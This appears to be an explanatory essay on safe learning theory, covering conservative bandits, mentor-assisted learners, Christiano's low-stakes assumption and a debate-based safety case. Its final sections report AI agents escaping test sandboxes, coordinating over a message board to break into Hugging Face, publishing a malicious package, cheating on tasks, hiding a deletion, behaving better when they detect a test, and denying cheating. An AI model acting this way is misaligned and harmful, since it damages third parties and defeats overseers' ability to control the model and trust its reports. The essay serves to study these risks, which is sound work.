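Kosoy's condition on the advisor is very demanding if a catastrophe could happen at any moment. Every delay then reduces the achievable long-term value, so the advisor would have to know the fastest way to remove the threat. An extension of the method relaxes this condition by dividing states into safe and dangerous ones and allowing the advisor, in dangerous states, a small probability δ per round of losing long-term value.

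In one example, disarming a device requires entering an n-digit binary code and confirming it. Confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe, which also happens by itself with probability δ in each round. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but it nearly always avoids confirming a wrong code and sometimes confirms the right one. The learner has a fixed number of candidate codes, which it can enter directly before letting the advisor decide whether to confirm.

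With a 30-digit code (n = 30) and δ = 1/n⁵, or about one in 24 million, the advisor alone would need on the order of a billion rounds, so the catastrophe would almost certainly come first. Someone who knew the code would face a risk of about one in a million. The learner's risk is at most of order n^(−1/4) if the effective horizon is n⁶ rounds. As the code gets longer, the advisor's own risk goes to 1 while the learner's bound goes to zero, though very slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound is still about 0.43 at n = 30 and reaches 1 per cent only for a code of 100 million digits.

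## Guarantees that cover every round, and what they require

Imagine a hospital that one particular accident would close for good. A learner's chance of causing this accident in round t, if it hasn't happened before, is 1/(t + 1). The risk is one half in the first round, 1 per cent in round 99 and about one in a million in round one million. Over a million rounds, the risks add up to

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,001 ≈ 13.4

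If we count each round's risk as its loss, this is a logarithmic regret, which is the best order that a consistent learner can achieve. But the hospital stays open only if every round passes without the accident, and the chance of that is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · 1,000,000/1,000,001 = 1/1,000,001

Thompson sampling picks W with roughly this probability.

### From sums to products

When the risk in each round is small, the chance of surviving every round is about exp(−total risk). A total of 0.01 leaves a 99 per cent chance of survival, while a total of 13.4 leaves almost none. Even a bounded total may be too large. If the risk in round t were 1/(t + 1)², the total would never exceed 0.65, but the chance of survival would fall towards one half.

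Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning that the total, not just the average per round, goes to zero as the horizon T grows. The total can't fall within a single run, because no round has a negative risk. It can be smaller for a longer horizon only if the learner takes more care in every round when it knows the run will be long. For example, a learner that spreads a total risk of 1/√T evenly takes a risk of one in a million per round over 10,000 rounds, but one in a billion per round over a million rounds.

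Replacing the sum with a product is not enough if the guarantee then averages over the rounds. Plaut and colleagues mention earlier work on bandits that maximises the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product. In the hospital example, the geometric mean of the survival chances is 0.99999, even though the hospital almost certainly closes.

### Keeping the running total above a baseline

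Some guarantees cover every round but promise much less than survival. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. The current version is the default arm. If its mean reward is μ₀ and the company tolerates a shortfall of a fraction α, the learner must satisfy

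μ(A(1)) + … + μ(A(t)) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t up to T

The learner's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose the default arm is S and α is 0.1. Each play of S then adds 0.06 to the budget, and each play of W subtracts 0.44. After 1,000 patients on S, the condition allows the learner to give W to the next 136 patients in a row.

Conservative UCB first finds the arm that UCB would play. It then pessimistically estimates the budget after that play, using the lower end of each arm's confidence interval. If the estimate is negative, it plays the default arm instead. An untried arm might have a mean of zero, so the algorithm must play S nine times before it can play W. As long as the lower end of W's interval is at zero, at most one patient in ten gets W.

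This limits how often patients get W, but it doesn't reduce how many eventually get it. With the simplest confidence intervals that Wu and colleagues give, δ = 0.05 and an average for W near 0.1, the learner needs about 144 plays to rule W out. A learner that used the same intervals without the condition would give W to the first 144 patients, while Conservative UCB spreads these plays over about the first 1,440.

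Conservative UCB meets the condition with a modest increase in regret. With K alternative arms, it adds a term of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor. A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, plays the default arm until it has built up enough budget for the whole run, which multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case, even if the condition has to hold only in the last round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies rewards that depend linearly on known features of each action. In that setting, the regret added by caution does not grow with T.

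A limit on the running total makes sense for revenue, because money from one customer can make up for a loss on another, but it protects individual patients much less. It also uses mean rewards, so R's rare disasters would count only through their effect on the mean. Wu and colleagues assume rewards that exclude an arm like R, but under a condition of the same form, treating about 14 patients with S would permit one play of R.

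### A limit on each action

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require every single action to reach a share of the baseline:

μ(A(t)) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀, for every t up to T

With S as the baseline and α = 0.1, each patient must get a treatment with a success rate of at least 0.54. Earlier successes can't make up for a play of W. But if S and W are separate arms, the learner can't find out whether W meets the standard without giving it to someone, so it would have to play S forever, even if W were better.

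A per-round constraint therefore leaves room for learning only if results from safe actions also give information about others. Doses of the same drug are a simple example. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, consider a trial that must find the most effective of several drugs without giving any participant an unsafe dose. In their basic model, both the effect and the side effect of a drug are proportional to the dose. The hospital knows the highest acceptable side effect and one safe dose of each drug, which may be too low to be useful. Their algorithm works in stages:

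1. It gives each remaining drug to a group of patients at the highest dose that it has shown to be safe.
2. It estimates the side effect per milligram, with a margin of error.
3. It divides the acceptable limit by the top of that range, which gives a new safe dose.
4. It drops any drug that could not match another even under the most favourable estimates.
5. It halves the error it allows in each group's average and starts again with larger groups.

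Suppose the acceptable limit is 1 and the side effect is 0.1 per milligram, so doses of up to 10 mg are safe. The hospital knows only that 2 mg is safe. The table covers this drug, one of two in a trial with δ = 0.05. Individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5, and for simplicity, assume each group's average equals the true value.

| Stage | Dose | Patients on this drug | Margin of error per mg | New safe dose |
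|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 mg | 12 | 0.25 | 2.9 mg |
| 2 | 2.9 mg | 58 | 0.088 | 5.3 mg |
| 3 | 5.3 mg | 255 | 0.023 | 8.1 mg |
| 4 | 8.1 mg | 1,094 | 0.008 | 9.3 mg |

The margin shrinks partly because the groups grow and partly because a higher dose makes the side effect easier to distinguish from noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm identifies the right drug and gives no patient an unsafe dose.

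### The cost in trials and regret

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of trials. Let e(i) be the effect of drug i per unit of side effect, and let Δ(i) be the difference between the largest safe effects of the best drug and drug i. If the noise has variance 1 and there is no other limit on the dose, the expected number of trials is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + e_best² + e(i)²) / Δ(i)², summed over the worse drugs

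The 1 in the numerator also appears in the usual bound without a safety constraint. The other two terms arise because the learner has to find out where the limits lie. If the acceptable side effect is 1 and the largest safe effects of two drugs are 0.8 and 0.5, the numerator is 1.89, so the safety constraint nearly doubles the bound. The bound applies even to a learner that may use any safe dose from the start. The algorithm comes close to it, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the starting doses and the limit.

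The proportional model excludes a drug that is harmless up to 5 mg and toxic just above it. Wang and colleagues have a second algorithm for side effects that increase with the dose in any pattern, as long as they never increase faster than a known rate. If the side effect at one dose is well below the limit, the algorithm can use that rate to calculate how far the dose can safely rise. This version allows side effects slightly above the limit, by an amount the user chooses.

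With several features, the safe actions form a region instead of a range of doses. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, start from a small region that is safe for every possible value of the unknown parameters. Their learner first tries random actions in this region. It then permits an action only if that action would be safe under every parameter value consistent with the results. Among the permitted actions, it picks the one whose reward would be highest under the most favourable of those values.

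Its regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, if the best safe action is inside the limit by a known margin. This is the same order as without the constraint. If the best safe action lies exactly on the limit, the bound rises to order T^(2/3), because the learner has to approach that action from the inside. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

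Moradipari and colleagues instead start from the baseline and add a small random change to it:

action = (1 − ρ) · baseline + ρ · random direction

Suppose the baseline's mean reward is 0.6 and no random direction can have a mean reward below −1. A mixture that puts weight ρ on a random direction then has a mean reward of at least 0.6 − 1.6ρ, which meets the standard of 0.54 if ρ is at most 0.0375. The learner uses such mixtures only about ln T times before its estimates are accurate enough for it to choose freely within the estimated safe region, and its regret stays near √T.

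The mixture has to be a real intermediate action, such as a slightly changed combination of doses. Choosing randomly between S and W would be acceptable on average, but some patients would still get W.

Later work applies per-round constraints to other problems. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) lets the user set one error probability for safety and another for the final answer. The learner needs extra trials because it has to explore at a known safe level first. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) shows that a network of learners can meet the constraint with little extra regret, even if each can communicate only with its neighbours.

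*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) considers many related problems at once. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of problems, so the bound for 1,000 problems is about 32 times the bound for one, rather than 1,000 times. The analysis assumes that the actions keep following a fixed random distribution, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the learner starts choosing them.

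All these constraints limit only the expected result of an action, and their proofs assume noise with light tails. They therefore don't protect against an arm whose average looks acceptable but which occasionally does enormous harm. A per-round constraint doesn't replace a regret bound either. With α = 0.1, it would allow a learner to give a million patients a treatment that works 54 per cent of the time instead of one that works 60 per cent of the time, which means 60,000 fewer cures.

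### Asking a mentor

A learner may have no known safe action to start from, because an action that is safe for one patient can be fatal for another. Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor instead. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's measurements, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action, which counts for that round.

The payoff p(t) is the chance that round t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The learner never observes it, just as a hospital can see whether a patient died but not how likely that was. Since the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, Plaut and colleagues define regret as

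ln( m(1) · m(2) · … · m(T) ) − ln( p(1) · p(2) · … · p(T) )

where m(t) is the payoff that the mentor's action would have had on the same input. Earlier versions of the paper used the difference between the two products, without logarithms. That definition is too lenient if the mentor is also likely to fail eventually. Suppose the mentor has one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. The mentor's chance of avoiding one throughout is then about 0.00005, so the difference can't exceed 0.00005 however badly the learner does. With logarithms, a learner that takes twice the mentor's risk in each round has a regret of about 10.

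The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new patients. Mentee and Kosoy's delegating learner uses prior beliefs about the environment, while Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the learner treats patient x as the mentor treated patient x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's chance with x by at most L times the distance between the two patients. In their example, a mentor's decision to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a similar 3.1 mm spot.

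### Why a few questions may not be enough

A learner that asks in every round is as safe as its mentor, but it never becomes independent. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the share of rounds with questions to go to zero. They prove that in general this is incompatible with safety. If the learner asks at most Q questions on average, its worst-case regret is at least of order

L · √( T / (Q + 1) )

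This grows without limit whenever Q grows more slowly than T. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding one goes to zero in the worst case.

In the proof, each patient has one measurement between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two treatments. The range consists of about √(QT) equal sections. In each section one treatment is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and the safe one varies independently from section to section. The learner asks about only a few sections and must guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time.

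With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, there are about 32,000 sections. Each wrong choice carries a risk of at most about one in 63,000, but the learner makes nearly half a million of them. Their risks add up to about 4, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 questions, the chance of avoiding it is about four in a million.

The theorem's proof requires an environment whose number of unrelated sections grows with the horizon, so it does not show that every learner that asks few questions will fail in practice. A mentor whose decisions follow a simple rule would be much easier to imitate.

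### When asking is enough

Their positive theorem requires such a rule. The learner must know a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the inputs. If it is finite, the theorem holds for any sequence of inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the policies can divide between two actions in every possible way. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be random enough that they can't concentrate on a few special cases.

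The difference matters even for very simple rules. The class of rules of the form "treat the patient if the measurement exceeds a threshold" has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing patients near the threshold.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes that policy's action only if the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

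The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with a million rounds, one measurement per patient and L = 1, the algorithm asks at random in one round out of ten. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most one in 10,000 to the risk, so the regret is about 0.01. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is on average at least 99 per cent of the mentor's.

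For n measurements per patient, and again apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds are

expected regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

expected number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret goes to zero as T grows, but very slowly with more measurements. With ten measurements, the regret bound at a million rounds is about 0.52, and the learner asks in about 720,000 of those rounds. Because of the logarithmic factors, even with one measurement and the simplest possible class, the bound on the number of questions falls below the number of rounds only after about 40 million rounds, if we set the other constants to 1.

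The guarantee also depends on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive minimum, and they recommend mentors who are almost always safe. They suggest that an application without such a mentor should perhaps not go ahead. They also prove that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are random. If abstaining is always safe, a learner with no mentor might abstain instead, as Liaw and Plaut's does.

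### Irreversible actions and ordinary rewards

The learner's only objective in that model is to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares its actions with the mentor's on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes in which some actions cannot be undone. The learner's objective now also includes high reward, and its actions affect which states it reaches. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, where both start from the same state and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. Regret therefore includes all the reward the learner misses after falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

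The proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. A learner that normally sees the right action after every round can make do with seeing it in a random share of rounds, at the cost of more mistakes.
2. Adding the similarity check turns this learner into one with subconstant catastrophe regret.
3. The same learner, without further changes, also has low regret in rewards.

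The third step is the most surprising, because avoiding catastrophe does not usually lead to high rewards. A learner could stay safe by doing nothing useful, but this one stays safe by acting almost exactly as the mentor would. Suppose that, over the whole run, the learner's deviations change the chances of moving to different states by a total of at most 0.01. We can then match at least 99 per cent of its runs with runs in which the mentor passes through the same states. Even if the learner earned nothing in the other runs, it would lose at most 0.01 · T on average. If we add the rewards it loses through the deviations themselves, regret in rewards is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, measured as a sum.

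A total that goes to zero thus becomes a total that grows more slowly than T. With n measurements per state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with one measurement and 534,000 with ten.

A sublinear bound of this kind protects less against late traps than early ones. If regret is 32,000, the learner can have at most about a 3 per cent chance of losing all its rewards from the start. But it could still enter a trap 32,000 rounds before the end in every run, because it would have few rewards left to lose. The subconstant bound from the second step covers late catastrophes, and it applies to the same algorithm if the risk of catastrophe satisfies local generalisation.

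Plaut and colleagues describe their result as, to their knowledge, the first no-regret guarantee for Markov decision processes with irreversible moves and infinitely many states, where "no-regret" means sublinear regret. Their conclusion omits "infinitely many states", but the qualification is necessary because, as they acknowledge, Kosoy and a 2019 paper by Maillard and others gave earlier guarantees for finitely many states. With finitely many states, a learner could eventually ask about each one, whereas a hospital never sees exactly the same patient twice. Kosoy's learner can outperform a poor advisor, but the newer algorithm is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor.

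The table compares the main results. Those in the first five rows also assume light-tailed noise.

| Result | What the learner has in advance | What it promises | With what probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A default arm | Running total of mean rewards stays above a share of the default's | At least 1 − δ, for all rounds together |
| Kazerouni and colleagues | A baseline policy; rewards linear in known features | The same | At least 1 − δ, for all rounds together |
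| Moradipari and colleagues | A baseline policy with known rewards; linear rewards | Every action's mean reward reaches a share of the baseline's | High probability, set by δ |
| Amani and colleagues | A small safe region; a linear safety limit | Every action respects the limit | At least 1 − δ, for all rounds together |
| Wang and colleagues | A safe dose of each drug; proportional effects | Every dose is safe and the final answer is right | At least 1 − δ |
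| Plaut and colleagues, first paper | A mentor; a simple class of policies; a measure of similarity | Chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's | Expected regret goes to zero as T grows |
| Plaut and colleagues, sequel | The same, with similar transitions in similar states | Average reward approaches the mentor's | Expected regret per round goes to zero as T grows |

For the first five results, the user chooses δ, and a smaller value requires more trials or more caution. Because δ is above zero, a guarantee that covers every round can still fail in some runs. The two results with a mentor have no fixed δ, but they guarantee little when the horizon is too short for their bounds.

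Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm in the sequel is not ready for practical use. It has to work through a very large set of policies and measure the similarity between states perfectly. To meet the second requirement, a real system would have to reliably recognise every unfamiliar situation, which remains an unsolved problem. They suggest that data collected beforehand could replace many of the algorithm's questions.

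They would also like to study cautious learning without a mentor. Someone who recovers from severe food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, even if nobody advises them. Their learner can't do this, because the mentor's answers are the only feedback it uses.

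## The low-stakes assumption in arguments for AI alignment

Learners with a mentor avoid catastrophe by asking before they act. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have also considered the case where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. Such caution is unnecessary there, because the system only has to behave well on average, so a regret bound is enough.

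Paul Christiano defined this idea precisely in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He roughly divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and handling catastrophes, and he started with the low-stakes problem because he knew how to define it.

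### Damage per decision and delay before retraining

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, y(1) to y(T). Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if it chooses y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The definition uses two more quantities:

- **ρ** is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two choices at one step. It limits the damage that a single decision can do, including all its later consequences.
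- **k** is the delay before retraining. The developer can train the system on all data up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most order

ρ · k · √T

Suppose a company uses a model to answer a million customer questions. A perfect answer is worth $1 and the worst answer is worth nothing, so ρ is $1. If k is 10, the bound is $10,000, ignoring constants, or 1 per cent of the $1 million that perfect answers would earn. Now suppose the model can also edit customer records, and one bad edit could cost $10,000. The bound rises to $100 million, a hundred times what perfect answers would earn.

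| Largest damage from one decision | Delay k | Bound for a million decisions | Decisions before the bound falls below the total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $10,000 | 100 |
| $1 | 1,000 | $1 million | 1 million |
| $100 | 10 | $1 million | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 10 | $100 million | 10 billion |

For any fixed ρ, the bound becomes informative if the run is long enough. But if one decision could close the company for good, ρ would include all its future earnings and would grow in proportion to T. The bound would then grow like T^(3/2) and never become informative, as with the traps in Markov decision processes.

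### Where the bound comes from

Start with a run in which an aligned model makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the real model one at a time, beginning with the first. If y*(t) is the aligned model's choice at step t, each handover costs U_t(y*(t)) − U_t(y(t)). Because U_t assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, these costs add up exactly to the total shortfall:

shortfall = Σ ( U_t(y*(t)) − U_t(y(t)) ), summed over steps 1 to T

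This is a cumulative regret in which no term exceeds ρ. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the method has regret of order √T against any fixed model, whatever inputs arrive.

Christiano says he can't prove the bound for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but he expects something similar to hold. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. He also argues that where gradient descent fails to find the best model, it should handicap aligned and unaligned models alike. In addition, he thinks any satisfactory alignment method has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

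The argument also needs a training objective that measures U_t exactly, which is impossible when the effects of a decision become known only years later. Christiano's fallback is to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

### What retraining can correct

A deployed model often receives inputs unlike its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. In the low-stakes setting, the developer doesn't have to anticipate these inputs. After a shift, the model performs badly until the developer has trained it on the new cases. Because each bad decision does little harm, the whole period of adaptation does little harm too.

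This need not conflict with the near-linear regret that learners can suffer when an arm's quality changes. That result compares the learner with the best arm at each moment, while Christiano compares the model with another model, which can respond differently to different inputs. If a single aligned model would do well both before and after the change, a regret bound against that model is enough. In his derivation, the aligned model used for comparison may improve during training. He suggests that a comparison with the best aligned model at the end of training would also work, though he expects that to be somewhat harder.

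Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the objective measures. Suppose each of the company's answers also does one cent's worth of damage that the objective leaves out, such as a slight loss of customers' trust. Over a million answers this adds up to $10,000, as much as the regret bound, and it keeps growing in proportion to T. If the harmful answers score slightly better than harmless ones, retraining makes them more common.

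Christiano doesn't regard low-stakes situations as safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand the steps, AI systems could still make things steadily worse. He chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective.

Christiano's low-stakes assumption is about the environment, so supposing that the AI is well behaved isn't enough to satisfy it. One commenter wondered whether the assumption might favour training methods that themselves raise the stakes. Christiano thinks the assumption doesn't help a method that creates high stakes, but he concedes that U depends on the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating. He has also described the case that the assumption most directly excludes, in which a model encounters new inputs and fails by dismantling the mechanism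 meant to correct it.

### Regret still to come

A regret bound limits total regret but doesn't determine when the losses occur. In an online discussion of Christiano's research plans, a commenter asked what this implies for a model that has finished most of its training. If the model's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the bound.

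The commenter had first suggested using up the regret during training, so that little would be left for later. Christiano called this extremely infeasible because developers don't know the exact bound and would have to find every mistake the model could make. He accepted that 1,000 wrong answers in a row were possible, but said that for some tasks he only needs an average.

His example was using one model, A, to check another, B. He hoped to train A on small subtasks, so that many calls to A could together solve a harder task, such as finding an input on which B behaves harmfully. If this search fails 10 per cent of the time, that doesn't mean B is dangerous on 10 per cent of its inputs. The developer can repeat the search, and one success is enough to reveal the harmful behaviour.

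If searches failed independently, six in a row would all fail only about once in a million times. A regret bound doesn't guarantee independence, so if it still allows 1,000 errors, the developer needs 1,001 searches to be sure that one succeeds. Christiano thought this would probably still take a tiny fraction of the training time. In a related discussion, a commenter worried that the checker might do well on most models and fail on the one that mattered. Christiano proposed devoting about half of the checker's tasks to the current model, so that failing on it would greatly lower the checker's average performance.

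The reply works because a failed search does no harm by itself, as in best-arm identification when the trials are contained, but it doesn't carry over to a model that acts in the world. The commenter also argued that the missing regret "might come due at any time after deployment", and that developers would then need more oversight and more data to make up for it. Human feedback may be very slow compared with AI, so developers would either fall behind their competitors or go ahead without enough feedback.

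Christiano agreed that the system could incur the regret later, and noted that this is true of any machine learning system. He thought that, if his approach worked at all, there was a more than 50 per cent chance of reducing the human part to small, simple questions or removing it altogether. He was not similarly hopeful about catastrophic failures, because corrective data generally comes too late.

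### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each claim, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its argument relies on Christiano's low-stakes setting.

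In debate training, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides who wins, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy even when the subject is too hard for a person to judge unaided. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
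2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The agent works in a datacentre with no external connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues give several reasons for treating this setup as low-stakes. The agent can affect the world only through what leaves the datacentre, unless it escapes. Debate covers every action it takes, and the developers keep retraining it on the results. The resets limit how many actions it can coordinate, the questions avoid value judgements, and the system is not extremely superhuman.

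Nobody knows where the judges go wrong, so in this argument every remaining error is treated as if a hostile expert had chosen it. Safety then depends on Z, the number of bad actions needed to sabotage the research. Suppose Z is 10 and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. It makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million.

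But the same error rate also allows ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others, in which case sabotage could succeed in one run in ten. By Markov's inequality, this is the worst case, so the average alone cannot guarantee a lower chance of sabotage. A critic of Christiano's approach raised the same concern about splitting a big task into small decisions, because bad decisions are more likely to be correlated than independent. Buhl and colleagues require each run to be isolated so that errors don't accumulate across runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

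Imperfect training also changes the regret bound. In a footnote, they suggest a version of order

ρ · k · √T + ρ · ε′ · T

The second term grows linearly with the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1 per cent, both terms are 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million. The average loss per decision never falls below ρε′, so making more decisions no longer compensates for a large ρ.

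In a high-stakes setting, a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome, so the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining only helps after an error, and a system could behave well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues don't expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to meet the low-stakes condition, but they hope that earlier systems could meet it and help with alignment research. One idea for high-stakes settings is to run the debate on proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out.

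They say the argument is not yet strong, even for low stakes. It needs evidence that the model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and they don't know how to get that evidence reliably. It also needs judges without large systematic errors.

### Agents that left their test environments

Developers may misjudge whether a setting is low-stakes. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server for installing software packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

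OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left a note for other agents on the package server on 12 May, and that an agent gained internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant. They had the server rebuilt, which wiped the agents' message board, and resumed testing. The agents soon rebuilt the board and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

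OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe their test infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Frequent training updates did not help. The delay that mattered was the time people took to understand what was happening, rather than the interval between updates, which a developer might take to be k.

The damage per decision was also larger than one would expect from a sealed test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

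The agents' errors were also not independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but communicated through the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had stopped because its next step would do unauthorised harm, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part.

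OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth incident.

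Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an average over all runs would have looked excellent. Yet if each such run does more than 23,500 times as much harm as an ordinary run does good, the tests as a whole do more harm than good. Anthropic draws a similar lesson about test environments that contain only fictional targets. A capable agent can be a threat even if its environment holds nothing sensitive, although such environments "may appear to be low-risk".

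The debate safety case assumes that the datacentre has no external connection and that every action in it goes through a debate. These incidents don't refute the safety case, because its assumptions didn't hold in them. OpenAI's test environment had a package server with internet access, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. But both companies had believed that their environments were closed, and a safety case would have to rely on the same kind of belief.

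### Eight thousand runs in a million

Most misbehaviour by agents is more ordinary. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. At these rates, the three models would cheat in 8,000, 80,000 and 186,000 of every million runs, respectively.

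A typical case of cheating by an agent may do little harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. If 8,000 runs in a million involve cheating like this, and each wastes an hour of someone's time, the average loss is about 29 seconds per run, and a useful agent easily saves more than that. But if one cheating run in 10,000 did serious damage, and these cases were independent, there would be a 55 per cent chance of at least one such case in the million runs.

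The true rate in use could be higher than 0.8 per cent. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so the figure may rest on only a few cheating runs. By the rule of three, even 125 runs with no cheating would show only that the rate is below about 2.4 per cent.

Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted the agent to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's share barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was quick and used only one environment, but it undermines the assumption that a rate measured in tests carries over to real use.

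Undetected cheating is another source of error. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on AISI's tests of five leading models on hacking tasks. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

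### Whether current deployments are low-stakes

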